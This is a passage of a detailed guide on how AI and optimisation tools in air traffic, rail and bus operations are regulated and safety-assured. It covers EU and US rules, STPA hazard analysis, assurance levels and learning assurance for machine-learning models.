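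The collision between an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, illustrates the weakness of relying on internal checks. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the same airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had access to the data. The collision does not prove that the FAA's double role as operator and regulator was at fault, because a separate regulator could also have missed the pattern, but it does show why someone outside the operating organisation should see the same safety data.

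#### The 2024 roadmap

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguished "learned" AI, which developers finalise before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. EASA's draft makes a similar distinction. The roadmap proposed starting with lower-risk uses and working within existing aviation safety processes. It stated the FAA's intentions but set no requirements for AI systems. It also predates the 2025 change in federal AI policy, so it is now mainly useful for understanding the FAA's thinking at the time.

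#### White House memorandum M-25-21

The main federal rules on the FAA's own use of AI are now in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, but not airlines or city transit agencies, and it affects vendors only through what federal agencies require of them.

The memorandum's strictest conditions apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that safety-critical functions of traffic control systems are high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular tool does not meet the definition.

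For high-impact AI, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions that reflect its real use
- write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone who did not develop the system
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who use it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer a remedy or appeal to people whom its decisions affect, where appropriate
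- consult users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply. An agency that can't comply has to stop using the system for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Limited pilot programmes can also be exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them.

An agency could argue that a flow tool's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision because the tool only advises and a traffic manager decides. That argument weakens as managers accept more of the tool's recommendations without working out an alternative. If, hypothetically, a manager accepts 98 of 100 proposed reroutes after a few seconds each, the output is in practice the principal basis for the reroutes.

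M-25-21 doesn't replace safety risk management. An FAA tool could satisfy the memorandum with good general testing and still need an air traffic safety panel to consider overloaded sectors. The FAA also applies the memorandum to itself, so the memorandum doesn't resolve the agency's double role.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 in its domestic law when it left the EU. NATS therefore notifies its changes to the Civil Aviation Authority, which decides which to review. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2024 the authority published a strategy for AI and principles on safety, transparency, accountability, fairness and the ability to challenge decisions. The strategy and principles guide the authority's approach, but it still grants binding approval under aviation law. NATS can't assume that evidence prepared for EASA's future AI specifications will satisfy the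 UK authority.

### Railways and the Common Safety Method

Regulation 402/2013 sets out a Common Safety Method that EU railways follow to assess changes. The "proposer", usually the company making the change, first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer decides whether the change is significant by six criteria: the consequences of a failure, novelty, complexity, how easily staff can monitor the change, how easily they can reverse it, and its combined effect with other recent changes.

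A hypothetical tool that sends dispatching advice straight to signallers shows how the method works. The interlocking limits the consequences of a failure, and the company can switch the tool off. Both facts suggest that the change is not significant, but the tool is also new and complex, which suggests that the change is significant. The last criterion matters if the company began with advice to dispatchers, then removed the telephone call, and now plans to let the software set routes. Together these steps remove most of the human checking, even though each may look minor.

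If the change is not significant, the company has to record its reasons and manage the risk through its ordinary safety management system. If it is significant, the company identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable on one of three principles:

- **Codes of practice:** the company follows recognised standards that control the hazard. This works well for signalling equipment, but a learned dispatching policy has few recognised standards to follow.
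- **A similar reference system:** the company compares the change with a system that has already proved acceptably safe in similar conditions. The earlier system has to have comparable functions, so an advisory tool would be a poor reference for one that acts automatically.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** the company estimates how often the hazard could occur and how severe it would be. A function whose failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths generally meets the target if it fails no more than once in a billion operating hours.

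The target of one in a billion applies to technical functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident. The failure of a dispatching program above an interlocking normally could not, but the company still has to consider indirect hazards, such as a train held in a tunnel.

An independent assessment body then examines how the company applied the process and what it concluded. The assessor can be part of the same company if it is sufficiently independent of the project. The company may disagree with the assessor but must justify this in writing. The company then declares that it has controlled all the identified hazards. The national safety authority normally sees the assessor's report before the changed system enters use only if the change also needs an authorisation. New trackside signalling, for example, may need one.

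EU main-line rail law largely excludes metros and trams, which follow national rules. The Common Safety Method is therefore not automatically a legal requirement for a metro's dispatching software, but it is a sensible model to follow.

### How the AI Act treats rail and road

The AI Act covers main-line rail in the same way as aviation. Article 106, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, amends the rail interoperability directive so that future rail rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

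The AI Act covers road traffic directly. Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if its developer intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The company that provides the system and the city or operator that uses it must each meet their own requirements. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market, under the scope provisions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

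The European Commission's *Article 107* adds a clause like the one for aviation to the law on approving motor vehicles. An AI braking system on a bus would therefore come under vehicle approval, while an AI system that controls the traffic lights ahead of the bus could be high-risk under Annex III. Metro traffic management is not on the Act's road list and, in most cases, falls outside the rail directive, so national rules have to fill the gap.

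#### The new dates

Duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, but the final law uses fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out.

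The first date matters most for a city with AI traffic signals. A system already in service by then generally becomes subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that buys such a system in 2027 should therefore require compliance in the contract.

The amendment also lets EU countries authorise real-world trials of high-risk AI in rail and aviation. The country must first adopt a framework for the trials, and existing sector rules still apply.

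### When an efficiency tool is a safety component

Vendors usually describe traffic optimisers as efficiency tools, but Article 6 of the amended AI Act still covers them if their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. This rule limits the preceding paragraph, under which AI is not a safety component if it is used solely for aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency that are unrelated to safety.

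A component therefore meets the definition if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them, whatever the provider intended. The introduction to the amendment, by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, gives more attention to intended purpose, which may encourage vendors to read the definition narrowly. But the condition about failure is in the binding text, so a vendor's sales material alone can't show that a component falls outside the definition.

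Whether an AI that gives buses priority at traffic lights is a safety component depends on the equipment around it. If a conventional signal controller enforces the pedestrian crossing times and prevents conflicting green lights, a bad prediction causes only delay, and the AI is probably not a safety component. If the AI chooses the signal phases and nothing else enforces those limits, it almost certainly is one.

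Flow management tools are harder to classify, because whether an overloaded sector "endangers" anyone depends on how much a regulator trusts controllers. There is a strong case for treating these tools as safety components, since flow management is itself a safety barrier.

The second branch may also have a gap. It refers to failure or malfunctioning, but some harmful plans, such as Louisville's school bus routes, come from software that works as designed. A regulator might count such a plan as a failure to serve the intended purpose. Until an authority or court decides, developers should treat an unsafe optimisation objective as seriously as a software fault.

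Some optimisers may not legally count as "AI systems". Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude certain established methods of mathematical optimisation, but the new annex for bodies that assess AI includes a category for systems based on search and optimisation. A conventional solver that decides the order of trains could therefore be classified either way. The Common Safety Method applies in both cases, so a railway gains little by disputing the classification.

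Even if an AI tool is outside the high-risk category, the company that provides it and the operator that uses it must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The 2026 amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Public transport in the United States

US transit agencies that receive certain federal grants must adopt a safety plan under Part 673 of the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) rules. The plan names an accountable executive and sets out how the agency will identify hazards, control risks and monitor the results. Rail transit agencies and larger bus agencies also need a process for changes that might introduce new hazards. A new dispatching program should go through that process, but the FTA doesn't approve the program.

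Rail transit agencies are also overseen by a state safety oversight agency. Under Part 674, the state agency approves each rail transit agency's safety plan, audits compliance with it, investigates accidents and can require corrective action. It doesn't necessarily examine each software change in advance, unless its own programme standard requires it. Federal rules don't require a comparable state body for bus systems.

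Federal law also generally bars the US transport secretary from regulating the routes and schedules of transit systems that receive these grants. This leaves service decisions to local authorities, but the federal safety plan can then cover a dangerous schedule only indirectly, as a hazard that the agency should have found. School districts that run their own buses, such as Louisville's, are generally outside this system and follow state and local rules.

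A different regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, oversees trains on the national rail network. It must approve positive train control, the US form of automatic train protection, on lines where the system is mandatory.

### Does planning and dispatching software escape prior approval?

Timetabling software for a main-line railway rarely needs approval from a safety authority. The economic regulator may examine whether the timetable treats train companies fairly, but not whether it allows enough time for passengers to board.

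The authority often has no advance involvement in dispatching software either, because even a significant change goes to an assessor who may be in-house. The authority steps in beforehand mainly when the change is part of a larger signalling project or when the software begins to control equipment that itself needs authorisation.

Bus routing software receives the least scrutiny. A European bus operator needs a licence and must follow working-time rules, and a US transit agency has a safety plan, but neither normally submits new computer-generated routes to a safety regulator. The AI Act's duties for road traffic would apply to the software only if it were a safety component of traffic management, which a route planner usually is not.

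It makes sense not to require approval for most of these tools, because a regulator that had to approve every timetable change would be slow and would learn little from most of them. The weakness is that the company decides which changes are harmless, often using the same information that led it to buy the software. EU air traffic law handles this better, because the provider must notify the authority of every planned change and the authority can choose which ones to review. The same rule could apply to railways and large bus operators when software makes or directly shapes traffic decisions, without the regulator having to approve all of it.

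An operator has other duties even when it doesn't need prior approval for a tool. Its safety management system still applies, authorities can carry out inspections later, and investigators will ask for its reasoning after an accident. The operator should therefore write down why it considered the tool harmless and what would have to change for that judgement to be wrong.

### Sector rules or a general AI law

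Supporters of sector rules argue that the danger depends on the system around the software. The same forecasting error may be harmless at one junction and serious in an airspace sector with few controllers, and an aviation or rail authority is better placed to tell the difference. Sector rules also cover conventional software, which a law limited to AI would not. Conventional software caused the UK flight-plan failure and most of the other cases on record.

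Where laws overlap, a company may also have to prove the same thing twice to different authorities. The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited this problem when they moved machinery from direct regulation under the AI Act to a sector approach like aviation's. The choice was contentious, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the list of product safety laws delayed the agreement.

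The first argument for a general law is that older rules may not address the risks the amendment lists: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. A general law can also cover services that have no strong safety authority, and set a minimum standard for vendors that sell the same model to bus operators, railways and airports. Sector rules can take years to write. Aviation has had the AI Act's clause since 2024, but the detailed rules for air traffic are not due until 2027.

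The case for sector rules is stronger in air traffic and main-line rail, because the authorities there already understand the surrounding safety barriers and can stop an unsafe change. It holds only if the sector rules on AI are adopted. Buses, and metros in countries with weak oversight, are covered by less sector law, so a general law adds more. The current AI Act fills only part of that gap, because it covers safety components of road traffic but not most routing and timetabling tools.

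### Who approves what

The table describes the usual position in October 2026. National law, a contract or a link to signalling equipment can add further approvals.

| Sector and place | Who decides before use | Main safety rules | AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control and flow management, EU | The authority selects changes to review. EASA certifies some equipment | Regulations 2017/373 and 2023/1768 | AI Act through Article 108. EASA's detailed rules are still in draft |
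| Air traffic control and flow management, US | The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, with its oversight office approving some changes | Safety risk management, and an in-service decision for formal acquisitions | M-25-21 for high-impact AI |
| Air traffic control and flow management, UK | The Civil Aviation Authority selects changes to review | UK version of Regulation 2017/373 | Guidance, with no general AI law |
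| Main-line railway dispatching, EU | The company, with an independent assessor if the change is significant | Common Safety Method, Regulation 402/2013 | AI Act through Article 106. Rail rules still to come |
| Metro and tram dispatching, EU | Depends on national law | National rules | No clear high-risk category for metro traffic management |
| AI traffic signals, EU | The provider assesses whether the system is high-risk and complies | National road traffic rules | AI Act directly, from 2 December 2027 |
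| Bus timetables and routing, EU | The operator | Operator licensing and working-time rules | Usually only the AI literacy duty |
| Rail transit dispatching, US | The transit agency, under a safety plan that the state approves | Parts 673 and 674 | No federal AI approval |
| Bus timetables and routing, US | The transit agency | Part 673, if the agency receives the relevant grants | No federal AI approval |

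## Identify the hazards and set the level of assurance

Most of these rules require someone to judge how much harm a tool could do, and the amount of evidence the tool needs depends largely on that judgement. Vendors often try to settle the judgement by calling a tool "only advisory" or "not safety-critical". An operator can test either claim by tracing what happens to the traffic when the tool's output is bad.

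### Testing the claim that a tool is "only advisory"

The FAA and its supplier have made several claims of this kind about SMART. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, says that traffic managers make every decision. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA says the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

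The tool could still affect safety even if all of this is true, because flights follow the routes that managers approve. EASA warned aviation authorities in September 2026 that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a flow tool wrongly recommends sending 12 flights around a storm through a neighbouring sector because it has missed eight other flights bound for that sector. The flow manager's screen shows the same undercount, so the manager accepts the advice. The sector's controller discovers the error when the extra aircraft arrive.

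If the advice is late, some of the 12 flights will already have passed the point where they could turn off. The manager can then carry out only part of the plan, and the remaining flights may have to hold in the air.

If the tool crashes, managers plan by hand. That is safe if they still have the skill and the staff, and if nobody has raised the sector's declared capacity in reliance on the tool. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that two dozen members of the US House of Representatives asked the FAA in November 2026 what would keep operations reliable if SMART failed.

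Everyone may also accept the advice at once. Each manager and airline dispatcher approves a few sensible reroutes, and nobody adds them up.

The claim that a tool is only advisory is a good safety argument if, in each of these cases, a person or device that does not rely on the tool can stop the error in time. A tool that suggests parking stands would probably meet this condition. The storm tool does not, because its manager has no other count to compare with the tool's.

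### Finding unsafe advice with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to do this tracing. It treats accidents as failures of control, which include but go beyond broken parts, so it can find harm from software that works exactly as designed. John Thomas describes four steps in the *STPA Handbook*:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
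2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why that could happen, and why people or equipment might fail to carry out a safe instruction.

For a flow tool, the main loss is death or injury. A short analysis can start with two hazards: aircraft come closer together than the separation minimum (H1), and a sector contains more traffic than its controller can handle (H2). The method keeps hazards and causes separate, so a failed forecasting server, which is a possible cause of H2, does not belong on this list.

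The control loop looks like this:

```
flow tool  →  flow manager  →  airlines and controllers  →  flights
    ↑              ↑                                           │
    └──────────────┴──── positions, sector counts, weather ────┘
```

Thomas distinguishes control from obedience, so a recommendation can be a control action even though the manager can refuse it. Pilots can disobey a controller when safety requires it, but the controller's instruction is still a control action. An analyst who prefers to treat the tool's advice as information should reach much the same results, because the fourth step also covers information that is wrong, late or missing.

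A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is not given when needed, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too briefly. The table gives one example of each for the flow tool, and one for a train dispatching tool.

| Tool and type | Unsafe recommendation | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow tool, not given | No reroute when demand for a sector is about to exceed its capacity (H2) | A supervisor has combined two sectors, but the tool still adds up their separate capacities | The tool must use the current sector layout and warn the manager if it cannot confirm it |
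| Flow tool, given | A reroute into a sector that is already full (H2) | The formula counts delay but not traffic in the receiving sector | The tool must not recommend a route that takes a sector over its limit |
| Flow tool, too late | A reroute so late that the aircraft has to turn across other traffic (H1) | The solver takes longer than usual on a stormy day | The tool must withdraw advice that nobody can use in time |
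| Flow tool, lasts too long | A reroute that stays in force after the storm has moved onto the new route (H2) | Nothing makes the tool reconsider measures already in force | Every reroute must have an end time, and the tool must recheck it at fixed intervals |
| Train dispatching tool, given | A hold at a platform that makes the next train stop in the tunnel behind | The formula gives a minute in a tunnel the same cost as a minute at a platform | The tool must not recommend a hold that stops another train in a tunnel |

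Each requirement reverses the unsafe action or removes its cause. The descriptions also refer to the real situation, not the tool's data. The receiving sector "is already full" even if the tool has missed some flights, so the analyst has to ask how the count could be wrong.

Under the handbook, an analyst cannot delete a row just because a safeguard exists. A controller may refuse traffic bound for a full sector, but the tool still should not send it there. In the railway row, the interlocking keeps the two trains apart but does not help passengers stuck underground.

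Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, groups causes by the part of the control loop that goes wrong. The controller may make a bad decision despite having good information, or it may receive bad information. A sound instruction may never arrive, or the process may not respond to it as expected. For example, if a manager approves a reroute but the airline's dispatcher never sees it, a better forecast would not help.

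The handbook calls the four types of unsafe action provably complete. That claim covers only the categories, so an analyst can still miss an unsafe action within one of them. Flow managers and controllers should take part in the analysis, because they know about circumstances that the software's documents leave out.

### Hazards particular to optimisers

#### An objective that omits a safety cost

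Developers who notice that a formula omits a safety risk often add a penalty for it, but the program can still trade that risk for less delay. If the formula weights 15 minutes of overload in a sector the same as 60 minutes of delay, the program will allow the overload whenever that saves more than 60 minutes of delay elsewhere. On a stormy day, this may happen many times. Safety staff therefore need to see the formula's weights as well as the list of things it counts, and to decide which of those things should have fixed limits instead.

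#### Plans with no slack

Airlines usually schedule more time for a flight than it needs on a good day. In May 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford suggested that AI could help remove all this padding, and estimated the saving at about a billion dollars a month, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). Some padding exists only because of congestion, which better planning might reduce. The rest absorbs delays from headwinds, slow boarding and storms.

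Suppose an aircraft makes five flights a day, and each has a one-in-five chance of taking ten minutes longer than its minimum time. With ten minutes of padding per flight, no delay carries over to the next departure. With no padding and no spare time on the ground, the aircraft finishes late on 67% of days (1 − 0.8⁵). Delays cause harm when many late aircraft reach the same sector outside their planned hours, or when crews approach their duty limits.

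#### Storms, closures and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in service. Storms and airspace closures cause it when managers most need good advice. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects developers to detect inputs outside the operational design domain (the conditions they designed and tested the system for) and to provide another way to keep the operation safe.

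According to the paper, this is fairly simple for tables of numbers and much harder for images or language. Even with numbers, checking each input separately can miss an unusual combination. A model's data may include many cases of strong winds and many of closed runways, but none of both during a strike in a neighbouring country.

The training period matters too. EUROCONTROL trained one of the concept paper's examples, a model of climb and descent rates, on flights from January 2018 to September 2020. This period includes the first months of the pandemic, when traffic collapsed. The collapse may have little effect on how aircraft climb, but a model of demand trained on the same months could learn patterns that no longer exist.

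At a congressional hearing in December 2026, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Washington's Reagan National Airport to divert. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he thought SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find other routes. That is plausible, but a forecasting model trained on past storms has few examples of unusual ones.

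#### False position data

Aircraft and buses commonly calculate their position from satellite signals. Jamming drowns out the signals and leaves gaps in the data, which software can easily detect. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones and can produce a position that looks normal.

EASA's concept paper says EUROCONTROL's flow system uses about five million position reports on a normal day and can recalculate a flight's path when the aircraft deviates from the predicted one. If false data showed an aircraft 80 nautical miles behind its true position, the system would expect it ten minutes late, assuming the aircraft flies eight miles a minute, and could count it in the wrong time period. Spoofing can affect every aircraft in a region, so these errors may not cancel out.

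Radar measures an aircraft's position independently, so air traffic software can check the position the aircraft reports against it. The software can also reject a jump in reported position that no aircraft could fly. A bus operator has no radar, so wrong position reports could make its holding program show an even ten-minute gap when two buses are nose to tail.

#### Many users of one forecast

A storm might leave a northern and a southern gap, each with room for 30 flights an hour. Forty flights are planned through the northern gap and 20 through the southern one, so moving ten flights south would balance them. Four airlines use the same forecast, and each sees room for ten more flights in the south. If each moves ten, the southern gap gets 60 flights and the northern gap none. The next update shows an empty northern gap, and the airlines' tools may send everyone back.

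Each recommendation was reasonable for the airline that received it, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. Someone has to allocate the space in the gaps, or at least share each airline's intentions before the others decide.

Acting on a forecast can also distort the data used to train the next model. If a tool predicts an overload and managers reroute traffic to prevent it, the records show a normal day. A model retrained on those records may learn that the same warning signs are harmless, unless the developers also record what the managers did.

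### Severity classes and assurance levels

STPA does not rank unsafe actions by likelihood, so engineers need another method to decide how much evidence each function requires. They usually start with the severity of its worst credible effect. ESARR 4, a EUROCONTROL safety requirement, defines five classes for air traffic, which AdaCore, a software company, reproduces:

| Class | Type of event | Effect on safety margins |
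|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | Complete loss |
| 2 | Serious incident | Large reduction |
| 3 | Major incident | Major reduction |
| 4 | Significant incident | Slight reduction |
| 5 | None | No immediate effect |

A slightly overloaded sector might belong in class 4. To leave it there, the engineer has to explain why the overload could not credibly cause the controller to miss a conflict and lead to a more serious outcome.

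Air traffic software then receives a software assurance level (SWAL), from 1, the most demanding, to 4. The usual method comes from ED-153, guidance from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. This method combines the severity of the effect with the likelihood that a software failure would lead to it. According to GlobalSpec, ED-153 also lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2013) calls for a reasoned assessment of the likelihood.

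A system that is only advisory can receive a lower assurance level at this point. An effect in the worst severity class leads to SWAL 1 if bad advice easily reaches the traffic, but it can lead to a less demanding level if dependable barriers make that very unlikely. An operator that claims the lower level needs evidence that the barriers work.

Developers often build a product before they know the customer's barriers. EASA expects developers to choose the assurance level they think customers will need, and expects each service provider to select equipment that meets its own safety objectives. A tool built to SWAL 4 for one control centre may therefore be unsuitable for another that relies on it more heavily.

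EASA's 2024 concept paper initially excludes AI components from the two highest software assurance levels, SWAL 1 and 2, because experience with such components is too limited and some methods of proof do not yet exist. If an analysis assigns SWAL 2 to a function, the designer has to use conventional software or change the design so that the AI part is less critical.

EUROCONTROL's climb and descent model falls within that limit, at SWAL 4. Its analysts considered what would happen if predictions were lost, incorrect or delayed. They required a check on each prediction, an alarm for slow responses and a fallback calculation from conventional aircraft performance tables. They also examined how the service would behave when nothing had failed, as any assessment of an optimiser should.

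Standards for developing such software are still being written. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-related systems, reported in June that the joint European and US aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026. ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI, was still a draft. It includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

Railways use safety integrity levels (SIL), which run the other way, from 1 to 4, the most demanding. Engineers decide how often they can tolerate a hazard and derive the level from the rate allowed for each function:

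| Level | Tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Nobody can measure such rare software failures directly, so for software the level determines which development and checking methods the team must use. Interlockings normally need SIL 4. Dispatching software above an interlocking often has no SIL or a low one, but each function needs its own analysis. For example, if dispatchers also use the software to close a track for maintenance workers, losing that closure could kill someone.

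Neither scale measures whether the optimiser has the right objective. A team can build an optimiser to SIL 4 and still give it an objective that leaves trains standing in tunnels.

### When a tool may need no qualification

Qualification means showing that people can rely on a tool for a stated use. EASA's suggested exemption applies only if someone fully and independently verifies the output.

Fully verifying an output means checking every result for every property that matters. A separate program can check in seconds whether a new timetable keeps to minimum headways, even if the optimiser took hours to produce it, but that check doesn't verify that crowds will fit on the platforms.

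An independent check must not share the tool's likely errors. A manager who approves the tool's plan by looking at the tool's own forecast is not an independent check. A second program that compares the plan with sector limits is better, but it isn't independent either if it takes its traffic count from the same forecast.

This makes the exemption hard to apply to forecasting tools. People can check a forecast against other sources, but nobody can fully verify it before the event. A forecasting tool that managers rely on to protect controllers will therefore usually need some qualification, even if a person approves every plan.

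### How often harmful advice gets through

Barriers can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. A tool gives 200 recommendations a day, and 0.5% of them are harmful, which makes one a day. If people catch 90% of the harmful ones and the next barrier stops 99.9% of the rest, the number that gets through is:

```
200 × 0.005 × 0.10 × 0.001  =  0.0001 a day
```

That is once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If people catch only 50% and the next barrier stops 99%, harmful advice gets through 200 × 0.005 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a day, or once every 200 days. That is 50 times as often with the same tool. People who rarely see a bad recommendation may stop looking for one, so an operator should not assume that they will catch 90%.

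The EU uses a related idea to rate the risk of aviation incidents after they happen. The scheme in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) bases the rating on how severe the accident could have been and how probable it was. The probability is estimated using a model of barriers and their effectiveness.

Multiplying the two miss rates assumes independence, meaning that the second barrier works just as well when the first has failed. In practice, the same storm may distract the manager and overload the controller. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and the barriers miss these shares of harmful recommendations:

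| | Calm days | Stormy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People miss | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Next barrier misses | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |

The averages match the 90% and 99.9% in the optimistic case. But the chance that both barriers miss has to be worked out separately for each kind of day:

```
0.9 × 0.05 × 0.0001  +  0.1 × 0.55 × 0.0091  ≈  0.0005 a day
```

A harmful recommendation now gets through about once every five and a half years instead of once every 27, almost always on a stormy day. The interval would be even shorter if the tool also gave harmful advice more often in storms.

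In its concept paper, EASA tells developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. This check matters for EUROCONTROL's climb and descent model because the AI module and the program that calculates the fallback share memory and processors. The analysts therefore had to assume that running out of either resource would affect both programs. They also assumed that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights could not occur, because testing would find any design fault that caused them. This second assumption looks weak, since bad shared data, such as a faulty weather file, could affect many flights at once even if the model's design had no fault.

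## Test the model and know what testing cannot show

An assurance level requires certain evidence, and most established methods of producing it assume that people wrote the program. For a learned model, developers also need evidence about the data and the training. Even then, testing can support only fairly modest claims about how rarely the model will fail.

### Why tracing code to requirements isn't enough

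Developers of conventional safety software start from written requirements, split them into smaller ones until a programmer can turn each into code, and record which lines of code meet which requirement. They can then use this record to find requirements that were missed and code that no requirement calls for. NATS's flight-plan software lacked the logic for duplicate waypoints, the sort of omission that tracing should reveal.

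Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If a program rejects any plan with trains less than three minutes apart, testers need at least one plan that it should reject and one that it should accept.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by thousands of fitted numbers, and engineers usually can't trace any one of those numbers to a requirement. Structural coverage doesn't help much. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

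EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International reviewed these gaps and concluded that the traditional methods were not sufficient on their own (*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, SAE International, 2021). The methods are still necessary, because ordinary software reads the flight data, runs the network and displays the result. In a hybrid tool such as Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB, engineers can also trace the optimiser's constraints to requirements in the usual way.

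### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with data it has not seen before. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so EASA calls the process W-shaped.

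In the invented example below, a control centre wants a model that forecasts how many aircraft will enter a sector in the next hour.

#### Define the operational design domain

The team lists the conditions in which the model has to work, such as sector layouts, traffic levels, weather types and available data feeds. It also sets the performance the model must reach, for instance a forecast within four aircraft of the true count in 95% of hours.

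Combinations of conditions soon outnumber the data. If the team describes the domain with six conditions and divides each into ten bands, there are a million combinations, but a year has only 8,760 hours. The team has to decide which combinations matter and exclude those it has too little evidence for. The centre needs another way to forecast traffic in the excluded combinations.

#### Set requirements for the data

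Developers then specify how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and check the data against that specification. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set that they do not use until the end.

The way the data is split between training and testing can change the result. Assigning flights at random puts flights from the same storm in both sets, so the model may score well because its training data included that storm. Keeping whole days together, or testing on a later season, gives a more realistic score.

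#### Train the model and freeze it

Training takes place offline. Developers record the data, settings and software behind each version so that engineers can trace a bad forecast to its source. Under EASA's guidance, developers must qualify the training tools to rely on them as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on the tools as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, fixed model.

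#### Verify the trained model

The team now runs the model on the test set and compares the results with the requirements. It should do this separately for each important part of the domain, because an average can hide a weakness, as it did with EUROCONTROL's delay model FADE. The team also checks how the model responds to small changes in its inputs and to unusual conditions.

If the model fails, the team may adjust it and run the same test again. After several rounds, the test set has in effect become training data, and the team needs a new one.

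#### Verify it again after implementation

The model that runs in the control room is rarely an exact copy of the one the developers trained. Engineers may rewrite it for different hardware or store its numbers with fewer digits to make it faster. Suppose the control room raises an alert when the forecast exceeds 40 aircraft. The trained model predicts 40.3, but the installed version predicts 39.8, so nobody gets the alert.

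EASA expects developers to document every such conversion and to show that it does not degrade the model. If the hardware or software later changes, developers must analyse which evidence they need to produce again. They also have to test the model within the complete system, where it receives live data in the format and at the speed of the real feeds.

#### What changes for reinforcement learning

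A program that learns by reinforcement generates its own training data by acting in a simulator, and those data change as its behaviour changes. It has no set of correct answers to check, so developers need evidence about the simulator and the reward, which largely replace the dataset.

EASA added reinforcement learning to its draft guidance in June 2026, and researchers are adapting existing assurance methods to it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) turns AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, into an iterative process for reinforcement learning. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision, a much simpler task than managing traffic at a busy railway junction.

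### Representativeness, generalisation and robustness

Three parts of this process are particularly hard: showing that the data represent real conditions, that the model will perform well on new data, and that small disturbances will not disrupt it. EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to look for practical methods in a two-year research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval).

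According to EASA, the MLEAP team evaluated complex aviation uses, identified and assessed some methods and tools, and proposed a development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. EASA used the first findings in its 2024 concept paper. MLEAP gives developers candidate methods, but they still have to show that the one they choose suits their model and its use.

#### Representative data can still leave gaps

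Data are representative if conditions appear in them about as often as they do in service. Such data are useful for estimating average performance but can contain very few examples of rare conditions.

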